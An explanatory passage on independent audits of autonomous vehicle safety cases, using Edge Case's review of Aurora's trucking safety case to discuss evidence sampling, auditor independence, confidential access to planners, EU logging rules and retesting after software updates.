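Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* reports on a three-month review by Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems. The firm examined the structure of the whole safety case and a representative sample of the evidence, and compared the documents with UL 4600, other industry standards and NHTSA guidance. It concluded that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

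This conclusion is about the safety argument and its upkeep. It supports the view that Aurora has a serious process for managing safety, but it doesn't measure how often the lorries leave too little room. Aurora's chief safety officer went further and said the audit had confirmed an "exceptionally strong foundation" for the technology.

Sampling also limits what a reviewer can find. Suppose a safety case contains 1,000 pieces of evidence, 20 of them seriously flawed, and the reviewer checks 100 at random. The chance of missing all 20 is about 12%. If only one piece is flawed, the chance of missing it is 90%. The report doesn't give Edge Case's sample size, so readers can't make this calculation for Aurora. A reviewer can reduce the risk by checking all the evidence for the most dangerous claims and sampling the rest.

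Aurora disclosed that its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. It said he had no part in selecting the project and didn't review or influence the findings, but readers have only the companies' word for this. The tie doesn't show that the findings are wrong, though a second review by a firm without such a tie would be stronger evidence.

### Independence, secrecy and access

A developer that pays the auditor, chooses the evidence and controls publication can influence the result without anyone changing a finding. The auditor should therefore choose the sample and the test scenes, and agree with the developer before starting that it may correct factual errors but can't block publication. The published report should state who paid for the audit and which requests for access the developer refused.

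Developers have good reason to protect their weights and training data, which competitors could copy. The EU rules offer a workable compromise, in which the manufacturer keeps its confidential analysis but must open it to inspection and preserve it for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. An auditor could examine a planner in the same way, by bringing scenes to the developer's premises, running the planner on them there and taking away only the results. The auditor can confirm that the tested planner is the one in the cars by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. The auditor should also keep some scenes secret so that the developer can't train on them.

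An auditor needs enough access to check each sub-claim in the safety case. The auditor can measure clearance in simulation from the planner's output alone, but needs further access to find out whether the candidates included a safe plan. If the developer refuses that access, the safety case should list the sub-claim as unsupported, even if the driving results are good.

The logs required by law are also too limited for checking how much clearance a car leaves on the road. The European Commission requires vehicles to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures, with the time, place and software version. A car that passes close to a cyclist without leaving its lane, touching her or braking hard triggers none of the listed events, so the manufacturer could comply fully and still have no record of the pass. An auditor who wants to check clearance has to ask, before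 the fleet starts work, for the cars to record measured gaps during ordinary driving.

### What to repeat after a software update

An update to the driving system can invalidate some evidence and leave the rest intact. Beuse and Lieu distinguish evidence about the product, which changes as engineers improve the system, from evidence about the development process, which needs revision less often. A valid process certificate is therefore little evidence that last month's clearance results apply to this month's planner.

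For the cyclist claim, the auditor can decide what to repeat by tracing which sub-claims the change affects:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained planner | Tests of inputs, trade-offs, candidates and driving; searches for violations |
| New perception software, same planner | The check that the planner receives cyclists; closed-loop tests with the new perception errors |
| New safety filter, same planner | Tests with the filter on; results for the planner alone still apply |
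| New city, same software | The comparison with local traffic rules and drivers; driving tests and searches on local roads |
| Required clearance raised from 1.5 to 2 m | Rescoring of saved trajectories; new tests only if the planner changes too |

Retraining is the hardest case because it may change the planner's choices in a few situations without changing its design or average score. If the claim requires 30,000 passes without a violation, the count restarts after retraining unless the developer can show that the old and retrained planners behave alike in the relevant scenes.

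Under the EU rules, the manufacturer must change the software's identification when a new version changes how a unit functions in a way that matters for approval. Engineers can often see which function they have changed in hand-written code, but retraining can alter thousands of small decisions at once. A manufacturer should therefore treat a retrained planner as a new version unless tests show otherwise.

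Even a correct description of an update may not show which rule to retest. For example, a change to intention prediction led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. After every update, the auditor should therefore run a fixed set of scenes for each hard rule, including scenes in which two rules conflict, and then decide which older results still apply.
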